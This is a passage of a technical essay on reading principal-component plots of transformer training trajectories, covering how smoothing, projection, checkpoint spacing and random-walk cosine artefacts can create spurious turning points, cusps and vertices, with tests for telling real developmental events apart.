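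The range of possibilities is wider for the language model, where an initial width of 50 could mean 50 steps, or 50 checkpoints spaced either 10 or 100 steps apart, which is 500 or 5,000 steps. A width of 5,000 steps would be more than twice the length of the third stage, which runs from step 6,500 to step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues have released their code, including a notebook for essential dynamics, and anyone who wants to reuse these widths or date a bend precisely would need to check the units there.

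Smoothing can shift a turning point in time as well as round it off. Suppose a score rises at 3 units per thousand steps and then abruptly starts to fall at 1 unit per thousand steps. The slope of the smoothed score at any time is 3 times the share of the kernel before the corner minus 1 times the share after it. This slope reaches zero when three quarters of the kernel lies after the corner, which happens 0.67 standard deviations too late. With a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, the turning point moves by about 1,000 steps, and with 6,000 it moves by about 4,000. If the score rises more slowly than it falls, the turning point moves earlier. It stays in place only if the turn is symmetrical, as in the four-input example.

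The beginning of the curve is especially unreliable. Near the first checkpoint, half of the kernel covers times before training began, so the software has to fill in values there, such as a mirror image of the data or a constant. With a kernel 15 checkpoints wide and SciPy's default cut-off, these values affect the curve for up to 6,000 steps. In the regression run, that includes all of the first stage and much of the second.

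Filtering is harder to interpret when checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The documentation for Scipp, another Python library, warns that a filter whose width is a whole number of points ignores the spacing between them, so the result may not be meaningful. With logarithmic spacing, such a filter averages over a few steps early in training and many thousands later. This may be reasonable if the researcher wants to treat training on a logarithmic time scale, but it should be a deliberate choice.

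Publishing the raw scores alongside the smoothed curves lets readers see whether a bend is visible without smoothing. Carroll and colleagues do this with their lightly smoothed curves. Repeating the analysis at half and double the smoothing width would show how much the bend's timing depends on the filter.

### Plotting and reading the components

Three principal components can be plotted against each other in three pairs. These plots show the path's shape but not its speed. If a network changed rapidly for a thousand steps and then stopped changing for a hundred thousand, the second period would appear as a single dot. Researchers therefore also plot each score against time to find when a turning point occurred. A logarithmic time axis stretches the early part of this plot, but it preserves the order of events, so it can't create or remove a turning point.

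The first three components together explain 78 per cent of the variance in each model. The plot of PC 1 against PC 2 covers 71 per cent of the language model's variance and 73 per cent of the regression model's. The plot of PC 2 against PC 3 is the same size but covers only 22 and 13 per cent, respectively. Stretching a narrow component to fill the frame makes gentle bends along it look sharper, so angles and curvature can be judged reliably only when both axes use the same scale.

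To learn what changed in the model's behaviour at a bend in a score, one can look beyond the score to the component itself, which assigns a number to every recorded output. In the four-input example, the second component is positive for inputs 1 and 2 and negative for inputs 3 and 4, so it contrasts the two pairs. Hoogland and colleagues examined the language model's components in the same way. In the first component, many of the large positive numbers belong to places where the next token begins with a space, which usually means a new word, and many of the large negative ones belong to places where it continues the current word. The second component is harder to describe, since both its large positive and its large negative numbers often belong to places where a new word begins. The researchers caution that principal components may have no direct interpretation in general.

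## Turning points, cusps and vertices on a projected curve

Hoogland and colleagues plot one PC score against another and look for cusps and vertices. A cusp is a sharp point, and a vertex is a place where the curve follows a circle unusually closely, typically at the tightest part of a bend. Both terms have exact definitions in the geometry of plane curves, for which the paper refers to the textbook *Curves and Singularities* (Bruce and Giblin, 1992). The book's second chapter, *Curves, and functions on them*, describes curves traced by a moving point, with one position for each time t. A PC plot is such a curve, with the training step as the time.

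### Velocity and curvature

The curve is γ(t) = (X(t), Y(t)), where X(t) is the horizontal score and Y(t) is the vertical score. Its velocity is γ′ = (X′, Y′), where the prime means the rate of change over time. The velocity points in the direction of travel, and its length is the speed.

A score has a turning point when its rate of change passes through zero. If only Y turns, the curve is horizontal at that moment, and if only X turns, it is vertical. If both turn at once, the velocity is zero.

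In the four-input example, the scores t and (t² − 2)/2 trace the parabola γ(t) = (t, (t² − 2)/2), whose velocity is (1, t). The vertical score has a turning point at t = 0, but the velocity is never zero because the horizontal score always rises at the same rate.

Curvature measures how quickly the direction of travel rotates per unit of distance covered. Giblin and Warder, in *Evolving Evolutoids*, give the formula

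κ = (X′Y″ − X″Y′) / (X′² + Y′²)^(3/2),

where the double prime means the rate of change of the rate of change. A straight line has curvature 0, and a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. The sign is positive when the curve turns left and negative when it turns right, and a point where it switches from one to the other is an inflection. For the parabola the formula gives κ = 1/(1 + t²)^(3/2), which is largest at t = 0.

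### Osculating circles and the evolute

The osculating circle at a point is the circle that fits the curve best there. Ghys, Tabachnikov and Timorin, in *Osculating curves*, construct it by drawing a circle through three points on the curve and letting the points move together. Its radius is 1/|κ|. Its centre is

E(t) = γ(t) + N(t)/κ(t),

where N is the direction of travel rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. As t changes, the centre traces a second curve called the evolute. For the parabola, E(t) = (−t³, 3t²/2). At the five checkpoints of the example, the values are:

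| Time | Point on the curve | Velocity | Radius of circle | Centre of circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | 11.18 | (8, 6) |
| −1 | (−1, −0.5) | (1, −1) | 2.83 | (1, 1.5) |
| 0 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | (1, 1) | 2.83 | (−1, 1.5) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 11.18 | (−8, 6) |

The centre moves down to the origin, stops there at t = 0, and moves back up on the other side. The evolute therefore has a sharp point at the origin, even though the parabola is smooth everywhere.

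Hoogland and colleagues use this to find vertices by eye. They draw many osculating circles in grey and the evolute in black, and look for where the circles bunch together. On the parabola, the circle's centre moves only 0.06 units between t = 0 and t = 0.2, so the circles drawn there almost coincide. Between t = 1 and t = 1.2, it moves 0.98 units and the circles are clearly separate. They separate because, by an old theorem, osculating circles lie one inside another and never touch where the curvature is positive and steadily rises or falls.

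The cusp of the evolute points towards the curve where the curvature is at a maximum, as it is here. Where the curvature is at a minimum, as on the flat side of an ellipse, the cusp points away from the matching part of the curve, so a reader who followed its direction would look in the wrong place.

### Order of contact and vertices

Order of contact makes "fits closely" precise. Choose a fixed point Q in the plot and let d(t) be the squared distance from Q to the curve. In the definition that Hoogland and colleagues use, the curve has contact of order at least k with a circle around Q if the curve meets the circle at that time and the first k − 1 derivatives of d are zero. The conditions, in which angle brackets denote the dot product, build up as follows:

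- Order 2: ⟨γ − Q, γ′⟩ = 0
- Order 3: also ⟨γ − Q, γ″⟩ + |γ′|² = 0
- Order 4: also ⟨γ − Q, γ‴⟩ + 3⟨γ′, γ″⟩ = 0

The first condition puts Q on the line perpendicular to the curve, and the second puts it at the centre of the osculating circle. An osculating circle therefore has contact of order at least three everywhere. Since the first two conditions determine Q, the third holds only at special times, which are the vertices.

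Giblin, Reeve and Uribe-Vargas (2021), in *Contact with Circles and Euclidean Invariants of Smooth Surfaces in R3*, use the same definition, under the name "4-point contact", and note that the radius of curvature has zero derivative at a vertex. Some authors give the order of contact as one lower, so comparing sources requires checking which convention each one uses.

For the parabola at t = 0, the centre Q is the origin, and

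d(t) = t² + (t² − 2)²/4 = 1 + t⁴/4.

The t² terms cancel, so the first three derivatives of d are zero at t = 0 and the fourth is not, which makes the contact of order exactly four. Between t = −0.5 and t = 0.5, the curve travels about one unit while its distance from the origin changes by less than 1 per cent. Hoogland and colleagues describe a curve that behaves this way as being in "orbit" around a point.

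No other point has this property at t = 0. The squared distance from (0, q) is (1 + q)² − qt² + t⁴/4, which has an ordinary minimum at t = 0 if q is slightly negative, and a local maximum there with a minimum on either side if q is slightly positive. The minimum is flat-bottomed only when q = 0, because the t² term vanishes.

### How little it takes to make a vertex

The acceleration of the parabola is (0, 1) at every moment, and the network's four outputs accelerate by (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) throughout the run. A steady drift in one direction plus a slow bend in another is enough to produce the curve's vertex at t = 0, even though the outputs change in the same way then as at any other time.

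Vertices are common for the same reason. If a curve runs nearly straight, bends, and runs nearly straight again, its curvature has a maximum somewhere in between. For closed curves, Ghys and colleagues cite the four-vertex theorem, which guarantees at least four vertices if the curve is smooth and strictly convex.

The fact that a vertex exists is therefore weak evidence that a network's development changed. Its timing is more informative, and so is the radius of its osculating circle relative to the size of the whole curve. On a parabola four units wide, a radius of 1 is a gentle bend, while a radius of 0.01 would mean the scores changed direction within a very short distance.

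Vertices do have an advantage over turning points, because they don't depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the researcher had saved the four-input network at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. The outputs would still follow the same parabola in the same plane, but PCA would choose different axes within that plane. The second score would turn at t = 2.14, near the middle of the new recording. The vertex would still be at t = 0, because rotating the axes doesn't change the curve's shape. A turning point that moves with the recording window is a poor candidate for a developmental boundary, and comparing it with the nearest vertex is a quick way to notice the problem.

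This advantage disappears if the researcher rescales one of the scores. A circle has constant curvature, but stretching it to twice its width produces an ellipse, which has four vertices, one at each end of its long and short axes. Dividing every score by its standard deviation before drawing osculating circles can therefore create vertices or move them. Changing the time scale, for example to a logarithmic one, alters the speed along the curve but not its shape, so the vertices stay in place.

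### Cusps

Bruce and Giblin mention a spot of paint on a train wheel, which traces a curve called a cycloid as the wheel rolls. The spot comes down to the rail, stops for an instant while the wheel keeps rolling, and goes up again, leaving a sharp point on the curve.

The standard example of such a point is the curve (t², t³) at t = 0. Its velocity is (2t, 3t²), which is zero at t = 0. The curve comes in from the right, stops at the origin, and leaves to the right, so its direction of travel reverses. Giblin and Warder call a point with zero velocity an ordinary cusp if the second and third derivatives point along different lines. Here they are (2, 0) and (0, 6), so the origin is an ordinary cusp. When a plane curve's velocity vanishes, the result is usually a cusp of this kind.

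A curve can have zero velocity at a point without forming a sharp point there. The curve (t³, t⁶) also stops at t = 0, but then continues in the same direction and traces an ordinary parabola. Similarly, if a network's outputs slowed down and then sped up again along the same path, the projected curve would show no visible sign of the pause, although the scores plotted against time would level off.

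After a momentary stop, the curve's direction depends on its first nonzero derivative. The curve doubles back if that is the second derivative and carries straight on if it is the third. Neither case produces a right-angled corner. If a plot shows one, the likely explanations are that the bend is rounded but very tight, that the checkpoints are too far apart, or that the scores stayed almost still for a while before moving in a new direction. Plotting the scores against time helps to distinguish the last case from the other two.

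### Cusps as limits of vertices

Hoogland and colleagues define a cusp more narrowly, requiring both the first and second derivatives to be zero. Their Lemma B.3 states that a curve has fourth-order contact with one of its own points, treated as a circle of radius zero, exactly when both derivatives vanish there. This lets them treat a cusp as the limiting case of a vertex, where the osculating circle has shrunk to a point.

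The narrower definition excludes ordinary cusps. The curve (t², t³) has a cusp at t = 0, but its second derivative there is (2, 0), which isn't zero. The cycloid's second derivative is also nonzero at its cusps. The curve (t³, t⁶) satisfies the definition at t = 0 even though it has no sharp point.

The paper's own definition of contact gives a weaker condition. Let Q be the point on the curve at the time in question, so that γ − Q is zero. The three conditions for fourth-order contact become

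0 = 0, |γ′|² = 0 and 3⟨γ′, γ″⟩ = 0.

The second holds exactly when the velocity is zero, and the third then holds automatically. Zero velocity is therefore necessary and sufficient for contact of order at least four, whatever the curve's second derivative is. For the curve (t², t³), the squared distance from the origin is t⁴ + t⁶. Its first three derivatives are zero at t = 0 and its fourth is 24, so this ordinary cusp has contact of order exactly four.

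The proof in the paper reaches the stronger condition by including one equation too many:

4⟨γ′, γ‴⟩ + 3|γ″|² = 0.

This equation comes from the fourth derivative of the squared distance, so it is a condition for fifth-order contact. If γ′ is zero, the equation implies that γ″ is also zero. The curve then leaves Q no faster than t³, so the squared distance grows no faster than t⁶ and the contact is of order six or higher.

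This only checks the definitions, and the result helps the method. The argument that cusps are limiting cases of vertices still holds, and it now covers ordinary cusps, which the stated lemma left out. It also fits the researchers' practice of looking for sharp points where the curve changes direction abruptly.

### What projection does to a cusp

A PC plot is a view of a curve that has many more dimensions. If three components are enough to describe the path, plotting PC 1 against PC 2 is the same as looking at the three-dimensional curve along the PC 3 axis. When the path moves straight along that axis for a moment, the first two scores stop changing and the plot has a cusp. The path itself can be smooth, and the network's outputs may be changing quickly then.

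The twisted cubic, (t, t², t³), is a simple example. Its velocity, (1, 2t, 3t²), is never zero. At t = 0 the velocity points along the first axis, and the curve viewed along that axis is (t², t³), which has a cusp at that point. Rutgers University's *Projections of The Twisted Cubic* lets readers rotate the curve on screen and find this view.

Kohn, Sturmfels and Trager (2017) explain in *Changing Views on Curves and Surfaces* that the image of a smooth curve in three dimensions has a cusp when the viewpoint lies on one of the curve's tangent lines. These lines together form a surface, so a viewpoint chosen at random in three-dimensional space has no chance of lying on it. But a viewpoint that moves continuously can pass through the surface, and the image then changes from one type to another.

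Tilting the view of the twisted cubic slightly makes the change visible. The image becomes (t², t³ − vt), where v is the tangent of the tilt angle. A tilt of 2.3 degrees gives v = 0.04 or v = −0.04, depending on its direction.

With v = 0.04 the cusp opens into a loop. The curve crosses itself at t = −0.2 and t = 0.2, and the loop between these times is 0.04 units wide and 0.006 high. With v = −0.04 the curve makes a rounded turn with an inflection on either side and no loop. Oset Sinha and Tari (2011), in *Projections of space curves and duality*, find the same sequence for cusps of space curves in general, with a crossing disappearing and two inflections appearing as the direction of view changes.

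In both tilted views the curve has a vertex at t = 0, where the osculating circle has a radius of v²/2, or 0.0008. If t runs from −1 to 1, the plotted curve is about one unit wide and two units high. At that scale, a reader would have to zoom in to tell the loop, the cusp and the rounded turn apart.

A cusp in a plot of two PCs therefore means only that both plotted scores turned at nearly the same time, so any remaining movement was in directions outside the plot. The regression model has an apparent cusp in its plot of PC 1 against PC 2, near step 34,500. Both of those scores have turning points close by, but the PC 3 score does not. Hoogland and colleagues report that some of their projections have points of zero velocity while the trajectory itself does not, so the model was still changing at the cusps.

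It would also be a mistake to treat a cusp, a loop and a tight bend as different developmental events. Different inputs or checkpoints would rotate the principal components slightly, which is enough to turn a cusp into either of the other two. An ordinary vertex is more stable because the derivative of the curvature changes sign there, so a small change in the view shifts the vertex in time but does not remove it. Even so, Hoogland and colleagues attach no particular meaning to a cusp or vertex in a single plot, and look for features that occur in all the plots at once.

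### Sharp points made by coarse checkpoints

A plot that joins checkpoints with straight lines has a corner at each checkpoint. The corners are more visible when the checkpoints are farther apart. If the researcher had saved the four-input network only at t = −2, 0 and 2, the plot would be two straight lines meeting at a right angle. With checkpoints at every whole number, the plot turns 53 degrees at t = 0 and 30 degrees at each neighbouring checkpoint. With checkpoints every 0.1, it turns less than 6 degrees at t = 0 and looks smooth.

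This would explain why Olsson and colleagues' plots show a sharp pivot where Hoogland and colleagues, who sampled their language model more finely, found a vertex. But the two papers trained different models, so the comparison doesn't directly test what finer checkpoints would have revealed in Olsson and colleagues' models.

A researcher who has a dense set of checkpoints can test whether a sharp turn is a rounded bend or a cusp without further training, by comparing the turning angle measured using all the checkpoints with the angle using every second one. At a rounded bend, the angle at each checkpoint is roughly the curvature multiplied by the distance between checkpoints, so it roughly halves when the spacing halves, but at a cusp it does not. For example, on the curve (t², t³) with one checkpoint exactly at the cusp, the direction changes there by about 169 degrees when checkpoints are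 0.1 apart in t, and by about 174 degrees when they are 0.05 apart.

Turning points depend on the first derivative of the scores, curvature on the second, and vertices on the third. If the derivatives are estimated from differences between neighbouring checkpoints and the noise is independent at each checkpoint, halving the spacing doubles the error from noise in the first derivative, quadruples it in the second and multiplies it by eight in the third. Vertices are therefore much harder to locate than turning points in noisy scores, and very closely spaced checkpoints help to find them only after smoothing.

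Smoothing also alters cusps. A Gaussian average with standard deviation σ changes t² to t² + σ² and t³ to t³ + 3σ²t. Apart from a small sideways shift, this has the same effect on the curve (t², t³) as tilting the view with v = −3σ², so the cusp becomes a rounded turn. A curve with a small loop, with v equal to 3σ², becomes an exact cusp, and a smaller loop becomes a rounded turn. The parabola keeps its shape and vertex and only moves upwards by σ²/2. A cusp on a smoothed curve may therefore have been a loop in the raw scores, and a tight vertex may have been a cusp.

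## Why random walks also produce turning points

A projected curve can have turning points and vertices even when each change in the data is unrelated to the one before. Suppose a network has four outputs that all start at 0. Between one checkpoint and the next it learns one of them, which rises to 1 and stays there. The four changes are equally large, and each affects a different output. PCA on the five checkpoints gives these scores:

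| Checkpoint | Outputs | PC 1 score | PC 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

PC 1 explains 65 per cent of the variance and PC 2 explains 18 per cent. The PC 2 score falls until the third checkpoint and then rises, although the network learned in the same way throughout.

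The turning point comes from how PCA defines its components. PC 1 separates early checkpoints from late ones. The PC 2 scores must be uncorrelated with the PC 1 scores, and the largest remaining difference is between the middle of the run and its two ends. The PC 2 score therefore has to move away from its starting value and then come back.

### From random steps to cosines

A random walk is a path in which every step is random and independent of the earlier ones. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and in 10,000 the angle between them is usually within about a degree of 90. The steps of the walk therefore behave like the four changes in the example, and the squared distance between two points on the path is proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances determine the projected curve, so all high-dimensional walks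 with steps of equal length produce nearly the same curve.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive this curve for long walks in very many dimensions. A short version of the argument uses XXᵀ, the matrix that compares checkpoints with each other, whose eigenvectors give the shapes of the scores. For T checkpoints separated by perpendicular steps of length one, it is easier to find the eigenvectors of the inverse of this matrix, restricted to lists of numbers that add up to zero. The inverse replaces each entry aₜ of a list by

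2aₜ − aₜ₋₁ − aₜ₊₁,

where a missing neighbour at either end counts as equal to the end entry. Now try aₜ = cos(θ(t − ½)). The two neighbours of any entry add up to 2cos θ × aₜ, so the expression equals 2(1 − cos θ) × aₜ. This is the original list multiplied by a constant, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The condition at the ends allows only θ = πk/T, where k is 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The PC 1 score is therefore half a cycle of a cosine, the PC 2 score is a full cycle, and the PC 3 score is a cycle and a half. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 1/[2(1 − cos(πk/T))], or about T²/(π²k²) for the leading components of a long walk. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 60.8, 15.2 and 6.8 per cent for the first three components.

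Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting PC 2 against PC 1 gives an exact parabola. PC 3 against PC 1 gives an S-shaped cubic, and PC 3 against PC 2 gives a curve with a loop. All of these are Lissajous curves, which come from plotting one sinusoid against another. The PC 2 score has a turning point halfway through the recording, and the PC 3 score has turning points one third and two thirds of the way through.

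The parabola also has a vertex at its midpoint, where the radius of the osculating circle is a quarter of the curve's width. Apart from its size, this is the same parabola as in the earlier four-input example, whose outputs followed a smooth formula with no randomness. A much tighter vertex in a plot of PC 1 against PC 2 would need another explanation.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Adding momentum, which carries part of each training update over into the next, doesn't remove the cosines.

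The effect is also visible in far fewer dimensions. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *the purposeful drunkard*, plots the top two principal components of random walks in 5, 25, 100 and 500 dimensions. The 5-dimensional walk looks random. A pattern starts to show by 25 dimensions, with 250 points, and by 500 the walk moves steadily from left to right, first falling and then rising.

### What the explained variances imply

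The explained variances of the two transformers are close to those of a random walk, especially for the language model:

| | PC 1 | PC 2 | PC 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |

The first three principal components of a random walk explain 83 per cent of its variance, even though every step goes in a new direction. The high explained variance in the last column is therefore not evidence that the transformers developed along only a few directions.

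The network in the opening example learned something at every step, yet its explained variances are also close to those of a random walk. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the language model was moving at random. PCA also ignores the order of the checkpoints, so two runs could have identical explained variances but turning points at quite different times.

The regression model fits a random walk less well. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that if a walk also drifts steadily in one direction, PC 1 captures the drift. Enough drift to raise PC 1 from 61 to 65 per cent of the variance would lower PC 2 only to about 14 per cent, whereas the regression model's PC 2 accounts for 8 per cent. A walk with steady drift therefore doesn't explain the model's figures, but that alone doesn't show whether the model's turning points mark events.

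### Cosines in protein simulations

Protein researchers ran into the same problem earlier. Berk Hess showed in 2000 that random diffusion has cosine-shaped principal components, and that the leading components of many protein simulations resemble these cosines. He concluded that many simulations were too short to measure a protein's large collective motions reliably.

In 2004, a user of the simulation package GROMACS asked on its mailing list about a plot that formed a semicircle. Hess (2004, *ED analysis*) replied that the first two components of random diffusion are a half cosine and a full cosine, which together produce this shape. The next day, Hess (2004, *COsine content of ED analysis*) listed three features that identify diffusion: the amplitude of component i is proportional to 1/i, the period matches the length of the simulation, and the cosine starts at its peak. He thought real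 motions were very unlikely to have all three.

Researchers can measure the resemblance with a quantity called cosine content. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, a page of the package's manual, defines it for the score pᵢ(t) on component i, over a simulation of length T, as

(2/T) × (∫ cos(iπt/T) pᵢ(t) dt)² / ∫ pᵢ(t)² dt.

This is the squared correlation between the score and the cosine that diffusion would produce, so it ranges from 0 to 1. According to the manual, values near 1 for the first few components mean the largest movements come from random diffusion rather than the forces that shape the protein's motion.

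That interpretation doesn't carry over to training, because other simple changes also have a high cosine content. If a network's outputs move in a straight line at constant speed, the PC 1 score has a cosine content of 0.99. If they jump once, halfway through the recording, the cosine content is 0.81, and if the jump comes a tenth of the way through, it is 0.22. A high value therefore doesn't distinguish diffusion from steady learning, and may come from a sudden change in the middle of the run. A low value is more useful, since it rules out a walk with equal steps.

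The same caution applies to proteins. *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis* (Palese, 2015) describes a suggestion, based on these cosine-shaped scores, that short protein simulations contain essentially only noise. The scores alone can't establish that, because slow, directed motion would produce much the same scores.

### Networks that learn and still trace parabolas

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the paths that the weights of two image classifiers, rather than their outputs, followed during training. They trained a linear model on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset for 10,000 steps, and ResNet-50-v2, a network with about 25 million parameters, on the ImageNet photograph collection for 150,000 steps. PCA on all of ResNet-50-v2's parameters was infeasible, so they first projected its weights onto 30,000 random directions. They recorded every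 step in short windows at the beginning, middle and end of training, and sampled the whole run at wider intervals.

In the middle of training, ResNet's projected path looked almost identical to a random walk. The main differences were that PC 1 explained more of the variance and the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein took this as a sign that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods. The resemblance was weaker late in training.

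The linear model behaved differently. Towards the end of training, its higher components looked like noise around a fixed point, as they would for a random walk pulled back towards a centre. Such a pull doesn't remove the cosines immediately, because in many dimensions the walk first spreads out as if no force were acting and only later settles at a fixed distance from the centre. In simulations of 1,000 steps, a pull that removed 0.01 per cent of the walk's displacement at each step barely changed the curves. At 0.1 per cent they began to change visibly, and at 10 per cent they were unrecognisable.

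ResNet reached an accuracy of 71.5 per cent on held-out images, so it was learning while its weights traced these curves. The experiment gives a strong reason not to interpret a parabola as two phases of training. But it doesn't rule out phases in a network with a parabolic path, because the projection would look similar if real changes were spread over many small steps.

### Smooth change and staggered learning

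Random steps are only one source of cosines. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn attributes them to smoothness and to time-shifted copies of one signal, both of which are common in data. He calls these waves "phantom oscillations" because they appear in the components even when nothing in the data oscillates.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, compares PCA on smooth data to a filter that keeps only slow waves. Many different signals look alike after such filtering, so very different datasets can have similar components. The shape of a component is therefore poor evidence about what produced it. A network's outputs are fairly smooth over training, since each update changes the weights only slightly.

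Time shifts are especially relevant to language models. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through an example in which every neuron has the same response z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

One component would describe all the neurons if there were no shifts. The shifts add a second component that follows z′, the slope of the response, although there is still only one kind of signal.

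We can replace the neurons with a network's outputs and let z be an S-shaped rise. If all the outputs rise at slightly different times, the PC 1 score follows the S and the PC 2 score follows the slope of the S, which climbs to a peak and falls back. The turning point marks the average time of learning, but no stage begins or ends there.

If the learning times are spread much more widely, the network becomes the one from the opening example, with more outputs. When the outputs switch one by one at a constant rate, the squared distance between two checkpoints is the number of outputs that switched between them. A random walk has exactly the same distances, so the cosines and explained variances are also the same. A language model that learns its tokens at smoothly spread times, as Wang and colleagues observed, could therefore have turning points in its PC scores even if its training has no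 stages.

### Uneven steps and the reply from developmental research

Hoogland and colleagues anticipated the objection. They treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis, the result to expect unless there is evidence otherwise, and accept that a turning point alone doesn't establish a developmental event. They also warn against dismissing every curve that looks like a Lissajous figure, because one stage of training might produce sinusoidal scores and dominate the plot while other stages have a different shape.

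To check, the paper plots the first four scores against time for both transformers, next to those of a random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the transformers' scores resemble the walk's cosines only during certain stages. This is evidence against a walk with equal steps. But a network's outputs rarely change at a constant rate, and a walk with unequal steps doesn't produce regular cosines either.

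For example, suppose the steps in the first tenth of a walk are three times as long as the rest, and the checkpoints are evenly spaced. The PC 2 score then turns 40 per cent of the way through instead of halfway. Its curve joins part of a fast cosine to part of a slower one, so it would match a regular cosine for only part of the run. In the language model, the PC 2 score levels off or turns near step 7,000 of 50,000. This could reflect a real event, but a random walk with much longer steps early on could also turn well before the midpoint.

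In a comment on *the purposeful drunkard*, one reader offers a more optimistic interpretation, in which PC 1 tends to act as a "developmental clock" if a system develops in stages, and PC 2 turns near the midpoint of development even when this is far from the midpoint in time. The reader reports seeing this in several systems but had not finished proving it. The pattern is hard to use as evidence of stages because, in the example with uneven steps, PC 1 also acts as a clock for a walk that has no stages, changing faster when the steps are longer.

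As long as the steps are perpendicular, the PC 1 score never reverses, the PC 2 score turns exactly once, and the PC 3 score turns exactly twice, however much the step lengths vary. Uneven lengths can change only the timing of these turns, so counting the turns is a better test than looking for cosines.

The regression model doesn't fit this pattern, since its PC 1 score turns near step 34,500. A random walk with a pull towards a centre can also produce a turn this early, only 7 per cent of the way through the run, because its PC 1 score can turn near the ends of the recording. But figures given by Hoogland and colleagues imply that the score has zero slope again near step 168,900, a third of the way through, which such a pull explains less easily. The outputs seem to have partly reversed along their main direction of change. A pure random walk is therefore an unlikely explanation for the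 regression curve, though this doesn't establish what caused the reversal.

### Tests for a suspicious turning point

The simplest test is to change when the recording starts or ends and repeat the PCA, which requires no further training. In a 50,000-step recording of a walk with equal steps, the PC 2 score turns at step 25,000. Discarding everything after step 30,000 moves the turn to step 15,000, while discarding only the first 10,000 steps moves it to step 30,000.

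By contrast, if a network's outputs move in one direction until step 20,000 and then in a perpendicular direction, the PC 2 score turns at step 20,000 in all three recordings. Changing the window therefore distinguishes a real event, which stays at the same step, from an artefact of the window. This test is still needed if we check the vertices instead of the turning points. A random walk doesn't stay in one plane, so a new recording gives a new projection, and the vertex of its parabola moves too.

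Resampling the checkpoints is a similar test. If three quarters of them come from the first half of an equal-step walk, the PC 2 score turns 41 per cent of the way through instead of halfway. The corner at step 20,000 would again stay where it was. A turning point that moves under either test may still reflect a real but very gradual bend, but its position is not a reliable boundary between stages.

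A more demanding test is to measure how far the output vector moves between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, then simulate many walks with steps of the same lengths in random directions. Applying the same PCA and smoothing to these walks shows which turning points would appear anyway. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made a comparison of this kind for a linear regression model with 10,000 weights. The steps shrank exponentially during training, and a random walk whose steps shrank at the fitted rate gave very similar curves.

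Noise can distort the matching if the outputs jitter around a slowly moving average. Each measured step then includes jitter that later cancels out, so the simulated walk will wander too far. Measuring distances over longer gaps between checkpoints can test for this. Doubling the gap doubles the squared distance in a random walk, quadruples it for steady movement in one direction, and leaves it unchanged for jitter around a fixed point.

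Another reader of *the purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test, which shuffles the data to break its correlations and compares the resulting eigenvalues with the real ones. This tests the wrong null hypothesis. Shuffling each output separately over time removes the dependence of each value on earlier ones. A random walk has that dependence, so it would differ from the shuffled data, as would a network with genuine stages. Shuffling whole checkpoints would not change the eigenvalues.

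GROMACS recommends comparing the components from the first and second halves of a simulation. A random walk moves in new directions in the second half, so the two sets barely overlap. But a network that learns different things early and late would also have little overlap, so this check is much less informative for training than for a protein in equilibrium.

A turning point that recurs across random seeds isn't an accident of one run, but it still may not mark an event in training. High-dimensional random walks nearly all produce the same curve, so an artefact will recur at the same step in every run with the same length and similar step sizes.

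Repeated runs are more informative when the suspected event happens at a different time in each run. If induction heads form at step 6,000 in one run and step 9,000 in another, a turning point that marks their formation should shift with them. The researcher would still need to compare each run with a random walk that has the same step sizes, because forming the heads might also change how fast the outputs move.

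## Forms: one point behind several projections

A cusp or vertex in a single plot may come from the viewing direction or the smoothing, so Hoogland and colleagues search for a time when all three pairwise plots of the leading PC scores have one. They mark each vertex by the centre of its osculating circle and each cusp by its sharp point. If one set of coordinates, Q = (q₁, q₂, q₃), fits the marked points in all three plots, Q and the time together make up a form.

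Multiplying each principal component by its coordinate in Q and adding the results gives a full set of outputs. Q therefore describes a function, although no checkpoint has to compute it. The proposal is that the model briefly circles this function during a "range of influence" before moving on. Hoogland and colleagues found two forms in the language model and four in the regression model:

| Model | Form | Step | Coordinates of Q | Range of influence |
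|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 7,000 | (99, −5, 14) | 6,500–10,000 |
| Language | 2 | 17,700 | (−21, 33, 30) | 17,500–25,000 |
| Regression | 1 | 2,500 | none listed | 1,800–2,600 |
| Regression | 2 | 34,500 | (343, −65, 45) | 30,000–40,000 |
| Regression | 3 | 106,100 | (61, 38, 21) | 90,000–125,000 |
| Regression | 4 | 168,900 | (−54, 63, 0) | 150,000–190,000 |

Regression form 2, for example, combines a cusp in the plot of PC 1 against PC 2 with vertices in the other two plots.

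### Waddington's landscape and Thom's forms

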